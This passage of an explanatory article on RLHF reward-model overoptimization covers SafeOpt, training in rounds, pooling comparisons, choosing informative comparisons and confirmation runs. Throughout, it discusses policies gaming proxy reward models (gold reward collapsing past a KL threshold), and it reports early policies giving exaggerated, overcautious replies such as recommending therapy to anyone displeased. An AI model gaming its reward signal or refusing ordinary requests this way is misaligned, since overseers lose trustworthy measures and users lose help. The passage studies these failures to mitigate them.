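| 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 2.07 |
| 2.07 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.57 |

The engineer reaches the peak without a dangerous run. An engineer who assumed L = 5 as a precaution could move only 0.05 on the first step. If the function dipped below 0.5 and then rose to a higher peak, SafeOpt would never cross the dip to reach it.

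The guarantee holds with high probability, but only under strong assumptions. It requires a safe starting point, the limit L, a function that fits the chosen Gaussian process closely enough and has a known bound on its complexity, and well-behaved noise. A laboratory could perhaps use its reference policy as the starting point. The limit L is much harder to supply for text, because a change as small as adding the word "not" can make medical advice dangerous.

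### Splitting the training into rounds

For reward models, the usual way to collect data along the way is to train in rounds. The laboratory optimizes a policy, has people compare its new responses, refits the reward model and optimizes again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for PPO to predict how much this helps. In a single round, a policy that moves a distance d gains d(a − b log d) in gold reward. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total is

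k × (d/k) × [a − b log(d/k)] = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

Splitting the distance d into k rounds therefore adds b d log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round peaks, its gold reward is bd, so covering the same distance in k rounds multiplies the reward by 1 + log k. Two rounds would give 1.7 times the reward of a single round, and four would give 2.4 times.

The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The distances roughly add up if each round starts where the last one stopped, since d grew about in proportion to the number of training steps. Constant a and b are harder to believe, because if each round went to its own peak, the formula would give k times the gain of one round, with no limit as k grows. The formula also fails at very short distances, so Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some number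 of rounds, which they didn't determine. They think the rounds help with the failures outside the training data that b represents but don't change the selection for noise that a represents.

### Comparisons from the trained policy

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried collecting new human comparisons along the way. Their reward models became less accurate at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added these comparisons to the older ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several stages of training at once.

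People clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early models. The other's was trained on the same number, split evenly among responses from the early models, best-of-n sampling and the newly trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. The training settings were also the same, so the difference must come from which responses people had compared.

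The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models, 70% on those from best-of-n and 67% on those from the trained policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so later comparisons may each improve the reward model less. If judges pick the better response with probability p, the number of comparisons needed to establish which of two policies is better is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². When p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, a laboratory needs about six times as many comparisons.

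The same project shows the problem with collecting data mostly from bad replies. To find harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two replies. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the reward model's training data contained few very good answers to harmful requests. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

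Many groups can't afford new human labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that training in rounds is widely reported to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin, but that open-source groups usually can't collect human feedback as they go. They used a preference model trained on existing open datasets instead. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that a 7-billion-parameter model trained in rounds beat versions trained with DPO and IPO on fixed data, as judged by a preference model and GPT-4. A fixed preference model can label new responses, but it adds no new evidence about what people want, and any bias it has, such as overrating lists, will recur in every round.

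### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested the choices a laboratory has to make between rounds. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, with almost no KL penalty. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

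After the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a same-sized sample from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round.

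The version that used only the latest comparisons never trained its reward model on more than 1,000 of them, yet it improved on the first round, which again suggests that where the data came from matters. But it was run with only four seeds. Pooling's advantage could come from having more data, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance below 2,000 comparisons, so a laboratory with plenty of data might gain less from pooling.

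They also compared ways of starting each new policy.

| Start of each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original policy | Most reliable, and improved each round |
| A blend of the last round's starting and final policies | Improved on average, but did not rescue badly overoptimized runs |
| The last trained policy | Average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

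The last row is closest to what Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, and it did worst. But each of its rounds was a full training run that could go far past the peak, while the formula assumes that each round covers only part of the distance. A policy that has learned to write one kind of bad response also produces little variety for the next round of comparisons. Restarting from the original policy avoids this, but it loses the progress from earlier rounds, and the distances no longer add up as the formula requires.

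Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their weights, did about as well as using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data. In most versions, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

More rounds wouldn't necessarily remove the rest. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if refitting it to responses from its own policy would give the same reward model back. Repeated refitting is certain to approach a stable point only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy. PPO doesn't guarantee that. The engineer can see why by fitting a new line around the current setting m and moving η times its slope:

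m_new = m + η(1 − 0.5m)

With η = 1, the settings are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the peak at 2. With η = 5, they are 0, 5, −2.5 and 8.75, each farther from the peak than the last, even though every new line has exactly the right slope.

### Which comparisons to collect

A laboratory that pays for each judgement wants the most informative ones. If a reward model is a weighted sum of features, a comparison between two responses whose features differ by z, and where the first wins with probability p, adds

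p(1 − p) zz′

to the information matrix M, which plays the part of X′X in the engineer's regression. A standard criterion, D-optimality, picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of M, and that is the one with the largest p(1 − p) z′M⁻¹z. The second factor is the leverage of the difference. The first is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.10 when they differ by 2 points and under 0.01 when they differ by 5. The best comparison is therefore between responses with similar predicted rewards that differ in a way people haven't yet judged.

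This works only if the features capture what matters. Gleave and Irving, for example, found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. But they didn't optimize a policy, and an optimizer can make a small group of responses matter far more than it does in a random sample. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed experimental design and the efficient use of comparisons among the topics they wanted statisticians to work on.

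Sampling responses from the optimized policy is a simpler way to find the errors that matter, but those responses need to be paired with the right alternatives. To fix the proxy that ranks responses correctly except for putting the worst 1% at the top, people must compare those bad responses with ordinary ones.

| Where the two responses come from | Useful pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 20 |
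| Both from best-of-100 | 464 |
| Both from best-of-1,000 | 0.1 |
| One from best-of-1,000, one from the reference policy | 990 |

With best-of-1,000, nearly every pair consists of two bad responses. The judges will choose the less bad one, but the laboratory will learn almost nothing about how bad both are. This is a good reason to collect data before the policy has gone too far, or to compare its responses with earlier ones as well as with each other.

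### A confirmation run for a language model

For a language model, the setting to confirm is the version of the policy that the laboratory plans to release. The laboratory draws new prompts, generates one response from this version and one from the previous version, and has people compare them without knowing which is which. The prediction to check is the average of

σ(r(x, new response) − r(x, old response))

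over the prompts. If the new responses score 2 points higher on each prompt, the reward model predicts that they will win 88% of the time. If they win only 70%, the real lead is about 0.85 points.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different stages of training. The policies improved, but not by the amounts the reward model predicted. Such tests are slow and expensive, so the researchers also tried a substitute. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. The researchers warn that this test isn't conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way.

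A confirmation run needs new comparisons, because if the laboratory picked the best of ten versions by win rate, the winner's measured rate is probably too high. After the run, the laboratory can add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data, but the next version will need another fresh set. The smaller the difference that matters, the more comparisons the run needs. With 1,600 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.25 points, so a true rate of 52.5% would be just detectable.

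### What new data can't correct

The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes training in rounds as effective but naturally expensive and time-consuming. An expert may need an hour to check a long answer, whereas a factory can measure a batch's yield with an instrument.

Spending more on new comparisons doesn't help if the judges are wrong, because the same judges repeat their mistakes in the new data and in any confirmation run. Experiments with a gold model, including the four-round one, also rely on a judge that can score any response, however long or technical. People may be unable to tell whether a subtle proof or a large program is correct, and a policy trained over several rounds may produce more such work.

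Some failures are too rare to find by sampling. If judges check n responses and find no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper confidence limit). So showing that serious failures occur less than once in 100,000 responses takes about 300,000 checks that find none. At a rate of one in 100,000, a model answering a million prompts a day would still fail ten times a day on average.

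Some data is too dangerous to collect even once. A laboratory that wants to know whether an agent will delete a customer's records should test it on a copy of the system rather than on the real records, just as an engineer wouldn't look for a reactor's bursting pressure by raising the pressure while the reactor is in use. But the laboratory then has to extrapolate from the copy to the real system.
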